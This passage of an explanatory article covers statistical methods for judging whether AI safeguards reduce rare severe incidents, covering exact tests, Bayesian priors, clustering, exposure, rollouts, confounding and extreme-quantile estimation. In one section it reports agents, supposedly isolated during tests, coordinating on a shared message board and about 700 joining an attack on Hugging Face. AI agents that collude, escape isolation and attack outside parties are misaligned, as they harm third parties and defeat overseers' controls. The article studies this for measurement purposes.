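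More miles are needed once deaths occur. Measuring a death rate to within 20% takes about (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, a test of about 5 billion miles has only a 50% chance of showing that they are safer at all, and a test of 11 billion miles has an 80% chance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before release, and called for other test methods, pilot studies and regulations that adapt as evidence comes in. They considered their figures optimistic because the human death rate is itself an estimate and had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

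Commercial robotaxi fleets have since grown well beyond 100 cars, so the figures in years are out of date, but the figures in miles don't depend on fleet size.

Critics have found two faults in RAND's arithmetic, but neither undermines its main conclusion. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND approximated the distribution of crashes with a bell curve, which is inaccurate for small counts. This criticism is fair for some of the results. For cars 62% safer than human drivers, RAND's formula gives a requirement of only about 243 million miles, in which one death would be expected. But the exact upper bound after one death in 243 million miles is 4.74 / 243 million, or 1.95 per 100 million, which is nearly twice the human rate. At 5 billion miles, with about 43 deaths expected, the approximation makes little difference. The blog Driverless Future points out that RAND counted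 deaths instead of fatal crashes, although one crash can kill several people. Using the blog's figures of 35,091 deaths in 32,166 crashes, correcting this would raise the 275 million miles by about 9%.

### Comparing two small counts

To judge a safeguard, the company needs to compare two rates. Suppose it runs equal numbers of sessions with and without the checker and sees three severe incidents with the checker and eight without. The rate ratio is 3/8 = 0.375, an apparent reduction of 62.5%.

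An exact test treats the total of eleven as fixed and asks how the incidents divide between the groups. If the two counts are Poisson and the true rate ratio is R, each incident has a probability of R / (1 + R) of falling in the protected group. If the checker has no effect, R is 1 and each incident is a fair coin toss. The chance of three or fewer heads in eleven tosses is

(1 + 11 + 55 + 165) / 2,048 ≈ 0.113

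Doubling this to allow for equally lopsided results in the other direction gives p ≈ 0.23. A useless checker would produce a split at least this uneven nearly a quarter of the time. The 95% interval for R contains the values for which three or fewer protected incidents and three or more protected incidents each have at least a 2.5% probability. It runs from 0.06 to 1.56, or from a 94% reduction to a 56% increase.

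The number of unprotected incidents needed for p below 0.05 rises quickly with the number in the protected group:

| Severe incidents with the checker | Fewest without it for p below 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 12 |

The absence of severe incidents in the group with the safeguard shows very little about whether the safeguard works unless the group without it has had at least six. Even six against none is consistent with the safeguard reducing severe incidents by only 15%.

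These thresholds make it easy to miss a good safeguard. Suppose the checker halves the severe rate, from 1 per million sessions to 0.5. With ten million sessions in each group, the expected number of severe incidents is ten without the checker and five with it, and the test will detect the difference only about one time in five. This chance of detecting a real effect is the test's statistical power. Raising it to the customary 80% would require roughly 70 severe incidents in total, or about 47 million sessions in each group.

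Low power also distorts the results that do reach significance. If there are fifteen severe incidents, a significant result requires a split at least as uneven as three with the checker and twelve without, an apparent reduction of 75% or more. If the checker actually halves the risk, a company that publishes only its significant results will therefore overstate the effect.

### What rare-event regression can fix

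Analysts often use logistic regression, which relates the log odds of an incident to the safeguard and to other features of a session, such as the size of the payment. The standard fitting method chooses the coefficients that make the observed data most probable. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, found that this method can sharply underestimate the probability of rare events, and proposed corrections. They also showed that researchers can keep every event but only a sample of the non-events, then adjust the model for the sampling. The company could study its ten severe sessions and 10,000 randomly chosen others, instead of all ten million, and lose little precision.

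When the protected group has no severe incidents, the data become more probable the larger the checker's assumed effect, so the estimated effect is infinite. Statisticians call this separation. David Firth's method adds a penalty that keeps the estimate finite and reduces its bias. Statistical Horizons' *Logistic regression for rare events* suggests there may be a case for always using this kind of penalty, whatever the sample size.

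In the simplest comparison, with equal exposure and no other features, Firth's method amounts to adding half an incident to each group. Six incidents without the safeguard and none with it become 6.5 and 0.5, an estimated reduction of 92%. One incident without the safeguard and none with it become 1.5 and 0.5, which is still an estimated reduction of 67%. But this result is no evidence of any effect, because a single incident has to fall in one group or the other, and its exact p-value is 1.

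Neither method adds information about severe incidents. This is a serious limitation when the protected and unprotected sessions differ, because correcting for confounding requires adding features to the model. A common rule of thumb allows one feature for every ten events, so with eleven severe incidents the model can include only the checker.

### How much depends on prior belief

Bayesian methods let an analyst combine the counts with other evidence. The analyst first describes which rates are plausible using a probability distribution, the prior, and the data then turn it into a posterior. For Poisson counts the convenient choice is a gamma distribution with two parameters, a and b. When b is above zero, this prior acts much like an earlier log with a incidents in b sessions. After x new incidents in n sessions, the parameters become a + x and b + n, and the average of the posterior is

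(a + x) / (b + n)

Suppose the company has seen no severe incidents in ten million sessions. Four analysts with different priors would reach these conclusions:

| Prior | Average rate before the data | Average rate after | 95% upper bound after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (a = 1, b = 0) | Undefined | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Jeffreys (a = 0.5, b = 0) | Undefined | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Optimistic (a = 1, b = 100 million) | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.027 |
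| Pessimistic (a = 10, b = 10 million) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.79 |

All rates are per million sessions. The flat prior treats every rate as equally plausible and reproduces the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for analysts who want to add as little information as possible, gives an average half that of the flat prior. The optimist's and pessimist's bounds differ by a factor of 29. With 100 severe incidents in a billion sessions, their averages would be 0.092 and 0.109, so the disagreement would hardly matter.

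*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) applies this reasoning to software whose failure could cause a disaster. Civil aircraft were required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. With a flat prior, a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing has a 50% chance of running for another t₀. A 50% chance of running for a billion hours without failing therefore requires a billion failure-free hours of testing, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine.

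A stronger prior reduces the testing required, but then most of the confidence comes from the prior. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer wants to be 50% confident, after a thousand-hour test, that a program will run for a million hours without failing. The observer has to be 45.8% confident before the test begins. A developer's good track record doesn't help much either. If all n of its previous products succeeded and nothing else is known, the probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1) / (n + 2), so eight successes leave a 10% chance of failure.

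In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini rejected two ways engineers had interpreted the argument. Some had taken it as a reason to stop using probabilities for design faults, and others as a defense of certifying software without such probabilities. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They wrote that faster computers had made far more simulated testing possible, but that this shifted the doubt to whether the simulation and the program that judges its results could be trusted.

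A record without incidents does more to rule out a high risk than a low one. At a workshop, Strigini (2025) described a system that an assessor believes, with 90% confidence, has a one-in-ten-million chance of a mishap per mission. If the assessor assigns the remaining 10% to a chance of one in a hundred, the overall probability of a mishap is about one in a thousand per mission. A thousand missions without a mishap would nearly rule out the higher chance and lower the overall probability to about one in seven million. If the assessor's doubt were instead about a chance of one in 100,000, the same thousand missions would barely change the overall probability. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, propose using early safe operation to support a gradual expansion while limiting the risk at each stage.

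### A Bayesian reply to RAND

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied a more cautious Bayesian method to RAND's question. An assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence can support. The method finds the one among all the priors consistent with those beliefs that gives the least favorable answer.

Suppose the assessor starts out 90% confident that a car meets its goal of being at least 100 times safer than human drivers. If there are no deaths, the least favorable prior puts that 90% exactly at the goal, a death rate of ε, and the other 10% just above the human death rate, h. Driving n miles without a death multiplies the odds that the car meets its goal by about e^(n(h − ε)). The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1 to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. That takes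 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. An assessor who starts out only 10% confident that the car meets its goal needs 476 million miles.

The reduction in miles depends on the belief that the car is extremely safe, and a single death can badly weaken that belief. After one death, the assessor with 90% confidence needs 3.88 billion miles to support a claim of 0.412 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a flat prior. This is because the assessor's beliefs allow for cars that almost never kill anyone, and a death is strong evidence against those. Changing the car also requires more miles. After 69 million miles without a death, an assessor who is 99% sure that a new version is no worse needs another 19 million miles to make the original claim for it, while one who is 80% sure needs about 170 million.

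Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that conservative bounds can backfire when used in later calculations, and that "it is better to be candid than conservative." Zhao and colleagues partly agree, showing that a prior chosen as the worst case for one question can give overly optimistic answers to another. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that even analysts who try to be conservative can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions when logs record a failure but not its type, such as whether a safety monitor raised a false alarm or missed a danger. The safest practice is to publish the prior, explain the evidence for it and show how the answer changes under other reasonable priors.

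### When 700 events are one

The calculations so far assume that incidents are independent, but AI agents can violate this assumption on a large scale. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tests with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, about 1,200 of them communicated on a shared message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR examined 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent.

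An analyst who counts 700 independent events gets a 95% interval for the expected number of about 649 to 754, which looks very precise. Counting one attack gives an interval from 0.025 to 5.6, a range of more than two hundredfold. The difference follows from how clusters affect the variance. If clusters arrive independently and contain M events each, then

variance of the count / average count = E[M²] / E[M]

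where E means the average over clusters. For independent single events the ratio is 1. For clusters of 700 it is 700, so the true standard error is √700, or about 26, times the one that the Poisson formula gives.

Whether we count agents or attacks matters even more in a comparison. Suppose a company tests a safeguard on half its agents, and one coordinated attack involves 700 agents from the unprotected half and none from the protected half. Counting agents gives a p-value with more than 200 zeros after the decimal point, while counting attacks gives one against none and a p-value of 1.

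The incident counts as one attack in an estimate of how often such attacks begin. The 700 agents still provide information about how far an attack spreads once it has begun. About 58% of the agents on the message board took part, but they were all influenced by the same messages, so this figure is weak evidence of what share would join next time.

A clean record is also weaker evidence when incidents are not independent. Suppose severe losses come mainly from attack campaigns that hit many customers at once, and a company completes ten million sessions in a month without one. By the rule of three, the severe rate seems to be at most 0.3 per million sessions. But if campaigns arrive at random over time, the company has observed only one month, and its upper bound is three campaigns a month no matter how many sessions it ran. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*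 (2022) gives a related result for autonomous vehicles. When test outcomes may be correlated, a record that includes failures can eventually support near-certainty that the death rate is below a bound. This is probably because testers can see whether failures cluster only if some occur.

The company can plan for dependence by deciding in advance what counts as one incident, such as all losses traced to the same attacker or the same faulty update. It should also assign the checker to whole groups of agents that can influence one another rather than to individual sessions. With equal-sized groups, it would then take at least six separate attacks, all on unprotected groups, to bring the p-value below 0.05.

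## How do growth and changing use distort the comparison?

Customers use the company's agent more each month, and for different work. A fair comparison of severe incidents with and without the checker has to allow for both changes, and the usual tool is a count regression:

log E[N] = log(exposure) + βD + γ′X

Each row of data might cover one customer in one month. N is the number of severe incidents in that row, and E[N] is its expected value. D is 1 if the checker was on and 0 if it was off. X contains the row's other recorded features, such as the share of sessions with access to a bank account, plus a constant that sets the baseline rate. γ contains a coefficient for each entry in X.

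β measures the checker's effect. Among rows with the same features, e^β is the rate with the checker divided by the rate without it, so β = −0.69 means the checker halves the rate. The model applies the same ratio to every kind of use unless the analyst adds separate effects.

The term log(exposure) is an offset, meaning its coefficient is fixed at 1 rather than estimated. This assumes that doubling use doubles the expected number of incidents.

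### Choosing a unit of exposure

Suppose an update lets the agent take on longer jobs. The company runs a million sessions before the update and a million after it, but the average session grows from 10 tool calls (single actions such as opening a file or sending a payment) to 40. Severe incidents rise from 10 to 20, so the rate per session doubles while the rate per tool call halves.

If each action is a separate chance of a costly slip, tool calls are the better unit. If the danger comes from one hostile document at the start of a session, sessions are better. Each unit has its own way of misleading:

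| Unit | What can change the rate when safety hasn't changed |
|---|---|
| Users | Each person uses the system more |
| Sessions | Sessions get longer or include riskier steps |
| Tool calls | The agent splits the same job into more steps |
| Agent hours | A faster model does the same job in less time |

The problem with sessions may be large. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the length of tasks agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. If customers made full use of this growth, a session would contain about eight times as much work after a year.

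A safeguard can also change the exposure. If the agent retries whenever the checker blocks an action, and these retries increase tool calls by 25%, the incident rate per tool call falls by 20% even if the checker prevents nothing. The company should use a unit that the checker can't affect, such as the number of jobs customers submit.

No choice of unit corrects the comparison if incidents don't grow in proportion to use. *Beyond Empirical Bayes* (2026) examines 2.9 million crashes on Ohio roads and models crashes as growing with traffic to the power α, estimating α instead of using a fixed offset. The estimates ranged from 0.49 to 0.70, depending on the type of road. At those values, doubling the traffic lowers crashes per vehicle by 19% to 30%, and a safeguard introduced during the doubling would appear to have caused the drop. The estimates come from comparing busy roads with quiet ones,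 so they may not describe what happens when one road gets busier.

For AI systems, the exponent could be above 1 because a popular product attracts more attackers. With an exponent of 1.3, doubling use would raise the rate per session by 23%, which could hide the benefit of a good safeguard. An analyst can estimate the exponent only if the data include both low and high use without the safeguard. If use grows steadily and everyone gets the checker on the same day, the analyst can't reliably use the regression to separate the effect of growth from the effect of the checker.

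Poor exposure data make this harder. *Beyond Empirical Bayes* reports a simulation in which the true exponent is 0.70. When an analyst fills in missing traffic figures from other features of the road and treats them as known, the estimated exponent falls to 0.39, with a narrow interval that excludes the true value. Public figures for AI use are often cruder than these filled-in traffic figures, like the GitHub stars that Abraham and colleagues used for deepfakes.

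### When a good safeguard comes with a rising rate

Suppose chat has 1 severe incident per 10 million sessions and agent use has 1 per 100,000. A company introduces a safeguard that halves both rates. Meanwhile, agent use grows from 10 million sessions to 100 million.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chat sessions | 90 million | 100 million |
| Agent sessions | 10 million | 100 million |
| Severe incidents in chat | 9 | 5 |
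| Severe incidents in agent use | 100 | 500 |
| All severe incidents | 109 | 505 |
| Severe incidents per 100 million sessions | 109 | 252.5 |

The overall rate more than doubles even though the safeguard halves the risk of every session. Without the safeguard, the later period would have had 10 incidents in chat and 1,000 in agent use, or 505 per 100 million sessions. The shift toward agents alone would have raised the rate from 109 to 505, and the safeguard reduced it to 252.5.

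A regression with only the offset and D would give e^β = 2.3, which makes the safeguard look harmful. Adding the type of session to X gives the correct 0.5. The company could also use standardization, which here means applying the new rates to the old mix of sessions. This gives 4.5 + 50 = 54.5 incidents per 100 million, half of the original 109.

Both methods correct only for the categories the company recorded. If customers first let the agent draft replies and later let it pay invoices, the risk of an "agent session" can rise just as the overall rate did in the table. Lin and colleagues argue that any claim about a deployed system includes the conditions of use, and that extending the claim to other conditions requires more evidence. An estimate from last year's agent sessions may therefore not hold for this year's.

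The correction also doesn't change the fact that 505 incidents occurred. A regulator may reasonably care both that the safeguard works and that severe incidents have nearly quintupled.

### Safeguards that follow a bad spell

Companies often add safeguards after a run of incidents. Some of that run was probably bad luck, so the next period would have been better even without the safeguard. This is regression to the mean, and road engineers have studied it extensively because authorities tend to put speed cameras where many crashes have recently happened.

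In *Statistical Advice*, an evidence review for the Scottish government, Maher (2013) describes a British evaluation in which fatal and serious collisions at a subset of camera sites fell by 54%. Of these 54 percentage points, 10 came from the national downward trend, 34 from regression to the mean, and 10 from the cameras. *Speed cameras do reduce accidents, say researchers* (2008) puts the cameras' effect at 19%, compared with 50% before correcting for regression to the mean. The two results roughly agree, because the trend and regression to the mean would have left 56 of every 100 collisions, and the cameras cut those 56 to 46, a reduction of 18%.

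The standard correction is the empirical Bayes method, which the engineer Ezra Hauer did much to develop for road safety. Hauer, Harwood and colleagues (2002), in *Estimating Safety by the Empirical Bayes Method*, recommend it whenever a site's accident record is connected with the reason for studying it. The method replaces the observed count before the safeguard, x, with a weighted average of x and the count expected at similar sites, μ:

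adjusted baseline = w × μ + (1 − w) × x, where w = 1 / (1 + μ/K)

K describes how alike the similar sites are. The more alike they are, the larger K is and the more weight their average gets.

Suppose a customer had six incidents last year, so the company switched the checker on for that customer. This year the customer has three, with the same amount of use. Similar customers without the checker average two a year, and K is 2. Then w = 0.5 and the adjusted baseline is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 4. The checker's estimated effect is a 25% fall, from 4 to 3, instead of a 50% fall, from 6 to 3. The calculation is the same as the earlier one with a gamma prior, except that the prior comes from data on similar customers.

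The correction is far larger for severe incidents. In one of Maher's examples, a site has 8 injury accidents and the model predicts 6.12, so the adjusted baseline is 7.55, close to the count. If a customer has one severe incident in a year, similar customers average 0.01, and K is 1, the adjusted baseline is about 0.02. Even if the company had not installed the checker, there was a 98% chance of a year without a severe incident, so a drop from one to zero after installation is weak evidence that the checker helped.

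The method depends on a good model of what to expect at similar sites. Maher says engineers must develop this model from sites unconnected with the treated ones, and it must be current. A company would have to fit one to its unprotected customers, and probably refit it after every major AI model release. It could avoid needing such a model by measuring its baseline after choosing where to put the safeguard but before switching it on. Maher recounts that Mountain and colleagues did this for 906 road sites, and the estimated effect of the treatments fell from 43% to 23%.

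Other customers have many incidents for lasting reasons, such as handling large payments. Empirical Bayes helps distinguish an unusually bad year from a dangerous use, but it doesn't remove the confounding caused by a company putting its safeguards on the most dangerous uses, as in the earlier payroll and scheduling example.

### Upgrades that arrive at the same time

AI companies often release new safeguards together with new models. If every customer gets both on the same day, the safeguard indicator D is identical to the indicator for the new model, and no regression can separate their effects.

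Mengesha and colleagues estimate that Americans sought support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harmful responses thus increased by a factor of about 1.7, while harmful responses per conversation fell by about 45%.

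That fall comes from figures OpenAI published about its own models. Mengesha and colleagues read them as showing that the share of undesired responses was about 60% until July 2025, 20% after GPT-5 was released in August, and 8% after an update in October. The drop from 20% to 8% is closer to a safeguard's effect because it compares two versions of GPT-5, while the earlier drop combines the effect of any new safeguards with everything else that changed between two generations of model. The estimate also assumes that other companies' chatbots improved at the same pace, for which there is little evidence.

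Late reporting can also make a newer safeguard look more effective than it is. If some losses take months to be reported, the latest months, when the checker was in use, will look safer than they were. The company can avoid this by counting only losses reported within a fixed time of each session, such as 60 days.

### Attackers who move

Some distortions occur because people react to the safeguard. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a month on the company's customers, split evenly between groups A and B. The checker reduces the share of attempts that cause a severe incident from 2% to 1%.

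| | Severe incidents in A | Severe incidents in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Checker in A, attackers stay | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Checker in A, 300 attempts move to B | 2 | 16 | 18 |
| Checker in both groups | 5 | 5 | 10 |

If 300 attempts move from protected to unprotected customers, protected customers have 88% fewer severe incidents than unprotected ones, but the total falls by only 10%. Protecting everyone would cut the total by 50%, provided the attackers don't give up or turn to another company's customers. All three figures are correct, but a company that wants to know what full coverage would achieve needs the 50% figure.

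Similarly, some drivers may have taken other routes to avoid speed cameras, which would exaggerate the benefit at camera sites (Allsop, 2010, *The Effectiveness of Speed Cameras*). In West London, however, casualties also fell across the wider road network, which is mildly reassuring about cameras. But attackers have a stronger motive to look for an unprotected target than most drivers have to change their route.

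Dividing incidents by attempted attacks would at least show whether the checker stops the attacks that reach it, but data on attempts are seldom public. Mengesha and colleagues point out that attackers don't announce themselves and failed attacks go unreported, and they could not classify the trend in either cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

A company can measure displacement by varying the share of customers it protects, for example a random 20% in some countries and 80% in others. If unprotected customers suffer more attacks in the countries with high coverage, attackers are probably moving to them from protected customers. This works only if attackers seldom switch between countries.

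### Random holdouts

The most reliable design is to keep the safeguard off for a random share of customers and on for everyone else. Both groups then go through the same growth, model upgrades and news coverage. The comparison still assumes that the safeguard neither shifts attacks to customers without it nor changes how likely incidents are to be detected. If some customers assigned to go without the safeguard turn it on anyway, the company should still count them in their assigned group. Otherwise, the groups will partly reflect customers' own choices, which will bring confounding back.

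In the earlier example of 100 million agent sessions, a 5% holdout has 5 million sessions and about 50 severe incidents, while the protected sessions have about 475. The estimated reduction would be 50%, with a 95% interval from about 33% to 63% if incidents are independent. The same holdout in chat would average half a severe incident, too few to estimate the reduction usefully.

### Staggered rollouts

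If a company can't leave anyone unprotected for long, it can introduce the safeguard in stages and use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in incident rates among early customers with the change among those still waiting.

| | Rate before, per million sessions | Rate after, per million sessions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early customers (checker on after) | 10 | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| Waiting customers (no checker) | 6 | 9 | 1.5 |

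The rate fell by 25% among customers who received the safeguard but rose by 50% among the waiting customers, so the estimated ratio is 0.75 / 1.5 = 0.5. A before-and-after comparison would show only the 25% reduction.

The calculation assumes that without the checker, the early customers' rate would have risen by the same proportion as the waiting group's. The more familiar version assumes the same absolute change, which can give impossible results for rare events. If the waiting group's rate had fallen from 10 to 4 and the early group's had started at 5, the expected rate would be −1. Causal Solutions' *Using Poisson Regression for Difference-in-Differences* therefore recommends the ratio version for counts and shows that a Poisson regression reproduces it.

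*Simple approaches to nonlinear difference-in-differences with panel data* (Wooldridge, 2023) extends the idea to rollouts with many stages. The analyst fits a regression only to periods when customers didn't yet have the safeguard, uses the regression to predict how many incidents protected customers would have had without the safeguard, and averages the difference between the actual and predicted numbers. This gives a separate effect for each wave of customers in each period. For a Poisson regression with the usual log link, a single regression on all the data gives identical estimates. The textbook chapter *Nonlinear Difference-in-Differences* explains that incidents don't have to follow a Poisson distribution, as long as the model for their average is right.

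The assumptions are hard for a growing AI product to meet. Customers must not change their behavior before the checker arrives, for example by saving their riskiest jobs for it. Protecting one wave must not affect the others. *Nonlinear Difference-in-Differences with Repeated Cross Sections* (Wooldridge, 2026), which covers data with different people in each period, also assumes a stable population. A company violates this assumption if its new customers differ from its old ones, but it could restrict the analysis to customers who were present throughout.

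Analysts can partly check the assumption about trends by looking at whether the groups moved together before the rollout. If they didn't, analysts can allow each wave its own trend, which can change the answer a lot. Wooldridge estimates how an immigration enforcement program affected enrollment in food assistance among Hispanic US citizens. The estimated drop was 1.9 percentage points with a linear model and 1.7 with a nonlinear one. Allowing separate trends raised these estimates to 3.7 and 4.6, a much larger change than switching models made.

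Such checks have little statistical power when severe incidents are few. Suppose each group in the table had 2 million sessions before and 4 million after. The rates would then be based on 20, 30, 12 and 36 severe incidents. Even with these 98 incidents, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.21 to 1.19, so the data are consistent with no effect.

### Comparing severe incidents with ordinary sessions

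Some features that affect risk take a lot of work to record. Finding out how much a customer relied on the agent, for example, may mean reading a whole session. King and Zeng's method makes this work manageable by keeping every event but only a sample of non-events. Epidemiologists call this a case-control study.

Suppose the company has 60 severe sessions in a year, 20 with the checker and 40 without. For each, it draws ten ordinary sessions from the same week, and 300 of these 600 had the checker. The odds ratio is

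(20 × 300) / (40 × 300) = 0.5

which for such rare incidents is almost the same as the rate ratio. Its 95% interval is about 0.29 to 0.88.

The ordinary sessions must represent the use that produced the incidents, and having the checker must not affect a session's chance of being selected. Growth makes these conditions easy to violate. If the company took all 600 ordinary sessions from December, when 75% of sessions had the checker, the odds ratio would be (20 × 150) / (40 × 450) = 0.17. The company would report an 83% reduction, mainly because the checker was less common earlier in the year.

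### Looking for confounding nobody recorded

A negative-control outcome is one that the safeguard can't affect but the suspected confounder would. For example, the company could count costly errors in invoices that customers' staff pay by hand. If these errors are also less common among customers with the checker, those customers are probably more careful in general.

Such a test depends on how well the two outcomes match. *Negative controls and how to use them* advises researchers to decide in advance which bias they are looking for and its expected direction, and to choose a control that the same confounding affects. It also notes that finding no association doesn't prove that confounding is absent, because two biases can cancel out. According to *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes*, severe outcomes tend to be less affected by uneven detection but may be more affected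 by confounding, so a control outcome that is affected by both can't distinguish between them.

The E-value measures how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to explain away a result. For a risk ratio RR above 1,

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

*Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* instructs analysts to invert ratios below 1 before calculating the E-value. The checker's 0.5 becomes 2, which gives E = 2 + √2 ≈ 3.4. To fully explain the result, a confounder would need a risk ratio of at least 3.4 with both the checker and severe incidents, or a weaker link with one offset by a stronger link with the other. The end of the interval closest to no effect, 0.88, gives an E-value of only about 1.5.

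No general threshold makes an E-value reassuring. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, recommend comparing the E-value with the effects of features researchers have measured. They also recommend reporting an E-value for the confidence interval as well as the main estimate. In a survey they discuss, 33 of 87 articles reported one only for the main estimate. They caution that even a large E-value is weak evidence if several important confounders are unmeasured.

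By this standard, an E-value of about 3.4 offers little reassurance for AI when the analyst can't separate agent sessions from chat. In the reversal example, agent sessions were 100 times as risky as chat. A confounder that multiplies risk by a, and is b times as common in one group as in the other, can bias the comparison by a factor of at most a × b / (a + b − 1). If a is 100, b only has to be about 2 for a useless safeguard to appear to halve the risk.

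### Is it right to withhold a safeguard?

Holdouts give the best evidence, but they leave people exposed to harm the safeguard might have prevented. Linda Mountain, one of the Liverpool researchers, said in *Speed cameras do reduce accidents, say researchers* that others had avoided control groups for speed cameras because leaving dangerous sites without them "could cost lives". Her group used empirical Bayes instead.

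The harm from a holdout depends on its size. If the checker halves the severe rate, leaving it off for 5% of the 100 million agent sessions causes about 25 extra severe incidents. Leaving it off for half causes about 250 and narrows the interval for the reduction only from 33–63% to about 42–57%, so the small holdout is much easier to defend. If the checker turns out not to work, neither holdout causes any extra harm, but the company doesn't know that when it starts.

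Not knowing whether a safeguard works can also cause harm. A company that wrongly trusts a safeguard may give its agent more access to money, and some safeguards cause harm, like the one that interrupted payments and caused late fees. Weak evidence also makes a good safeguard easier to cut. When British authorities were deciding whether to keep paying for speed cameras, Allsop estimated that removing them all would lead to about 800 more people being killed or seriously injured each year. He had to defend the cameras with estimates that depended on a correction for regression to the mean, which he called important but hard to estimate.

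A holdout is easiest to justify when experts disagree about whether the safeguard helps, the possible harm is financial, and the company agrees to compensate those affected. Justifying one is hardest when an incident could kill, or when the people at risk never agreed to take part, as with pedestrians near a robotaxi. If the company can install the checker for only a thousand customers a week, it can choose the order by lottery without delaying protection overall. It can also give every customer one of two versions of the checker and compare them, but it then learns only which version is better.

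Running the checker silently in unprotected sessions helps to equalize detection, but the company would sometimes be warned that its agent was about to empty a customer's account and would have to do nothing under the experiment's design. Staff should step in when the checker flags a possible severe loss, even though this removes some of the incidents the experiment was meant to count. The company can then estimate how often the checker catches severe losses, but it has to judge which of the payments it stopped would have caused one.

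## What do estimators of effects on extreme quantiles compute?

Even a well-run holdout leaves the company with few severe incidents to count. Counting also wastes information, because a loss of $90,000 is evidence about the chance of a loss of $110,000. Estimators of extremal quantile treatment effects use the size of every large loss. They estimate how quickly large losses become rarer as their size increases, with and without the safeguard, then extrapolate both estimates to losses that may be larger than any on record.

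Write q(1 − p) for the loss that a share p of units exceed, with a subscript 1 if every unit had the safeguard and 0 if none did. The quantile treatment effect is

δ(1 − p) = q₁(1 − p) − q₀(1 − p)

Suppose the units are customers, each followed for a year. If one customer in 2,000 would lose more than $100,000 without the checker, and one in 2,000 would lose more than $50,000 with it, the effect at the 99.95% quantile is −$50,000. This doesn't mean the checker saves any particular customer $50,000, because different customers may have the largest losses in the two cases.

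### Weighting the comparison

The standard estimator, which Sergio Firpo proposed in 2007, adjusts for confounding by weighting units. The analyst first estimates each unit's propensity score π, the probability that a unit with its recorded features has the safeguard. Protected units get a weight of 1/π and unprotected ones 1/(1 − π), so the kinds of unit that are underrepresented in a group count for more.

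In the earlier payroll example, 80% of payroll sessions and 20% of scheduling sessions had the checker, so a protected payroll session gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and a protected scheduling session a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. The 8 million protected payroll sessions and 2 million protected scheduling sessions then count as 10 million each, which matches the company's overall mix. For unprotected sessions, the weights are 5 for payroll and 1.25 for scheduling. The weighted number of severe incidents is 24 × 1.25 + 1 × 5 = 35 with the checker and 12 × 5 + 8 × 1.25 = 70 without it. Unlike the raw counts of 25 and 20, these correctly show that the checker halves the risk.

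Firpo's estimator applies these weights to quantiles. Its estimate of q₁(1 − τ) is the value of q that minimizes

Σ (Dᵢ / πᵢ) × (Yᵢ − q) × (1 − τ − 1[Yᵢ ≤ q])

Here Yᵢ is a unit's loss, Dᵢ is 1 if the unit had the safeguard and 0 if it didn't, and 1[Yᵢ ≤ q] is 1 if the loss is at most q and 0 otherwise. For the 95% quantile, each dollar by which a loss exceeds q adds 0.95 to the sum, and each dollar by which it falls below q adds 0.05. The sum is smallest when losses above q make up 5% of the protected group's total weight. The estimate for the unprotected group uses (1 − Dᵢ)/(1 − πᵢ) in place of Dᵢ/πᵢ.

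### Near the edge of the data

Firpo's theory covers a fixed quantile, such as the 90% quantile, in a growing sample. In 2018, Yichong Zhang worked out what happens to the same estimator when the quantile moves toward the edge of the data as the sample grows. The answer depends on how many observations one expects beyond the quantile. Deuber and colleagues distinguish three cases, illustrated here with 10,000 units:

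| Quantile | Expected units beyond it | Behavior of Firpo's estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | Errors are roughly normal, and an ordinary bootstrap gives valid intervals |
| 99.95% | 5 | Errors are not normal, but a modified bootstrap gives valid intervals |
| 99.999% | 0.1 | The estimator is unreliable |

Strictly, the three cases describe limits as samples grow, so assigning a single data set to one of them is a judgment call.

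A bootstrap measures uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data with replacement. A new sample as large as the original contains the largest observed loss about 63% of the time, so the bootstrap poorly estimates how much the top of the distribution could vary. Zhang's modified bootstrap draws smaller samples, and a sample of 300 from 1,000 observations contains the largest loss only about 26% of the time.

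In the last case, the estimate can't exceed the largest loss on record, which usually lies below the true quantile. Deuber and colleagues illustrate this with samples of 1,000 values from a distribution with γ = 1/3. Ordinary quantile estimates were strongly biased once the expected number of values beyond the quantile fell below one, while extrapolated estimates stayed close to the true value.

### Extrapolating from an intermediate quantile

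Deuber and colleagues estimate the effect at an extreme quantile in five steps:

1. Estimate the propensity scores, using a logistic regression that can include more terms as the sample grows.
2. Weight the protected and unprotected units by these scores.
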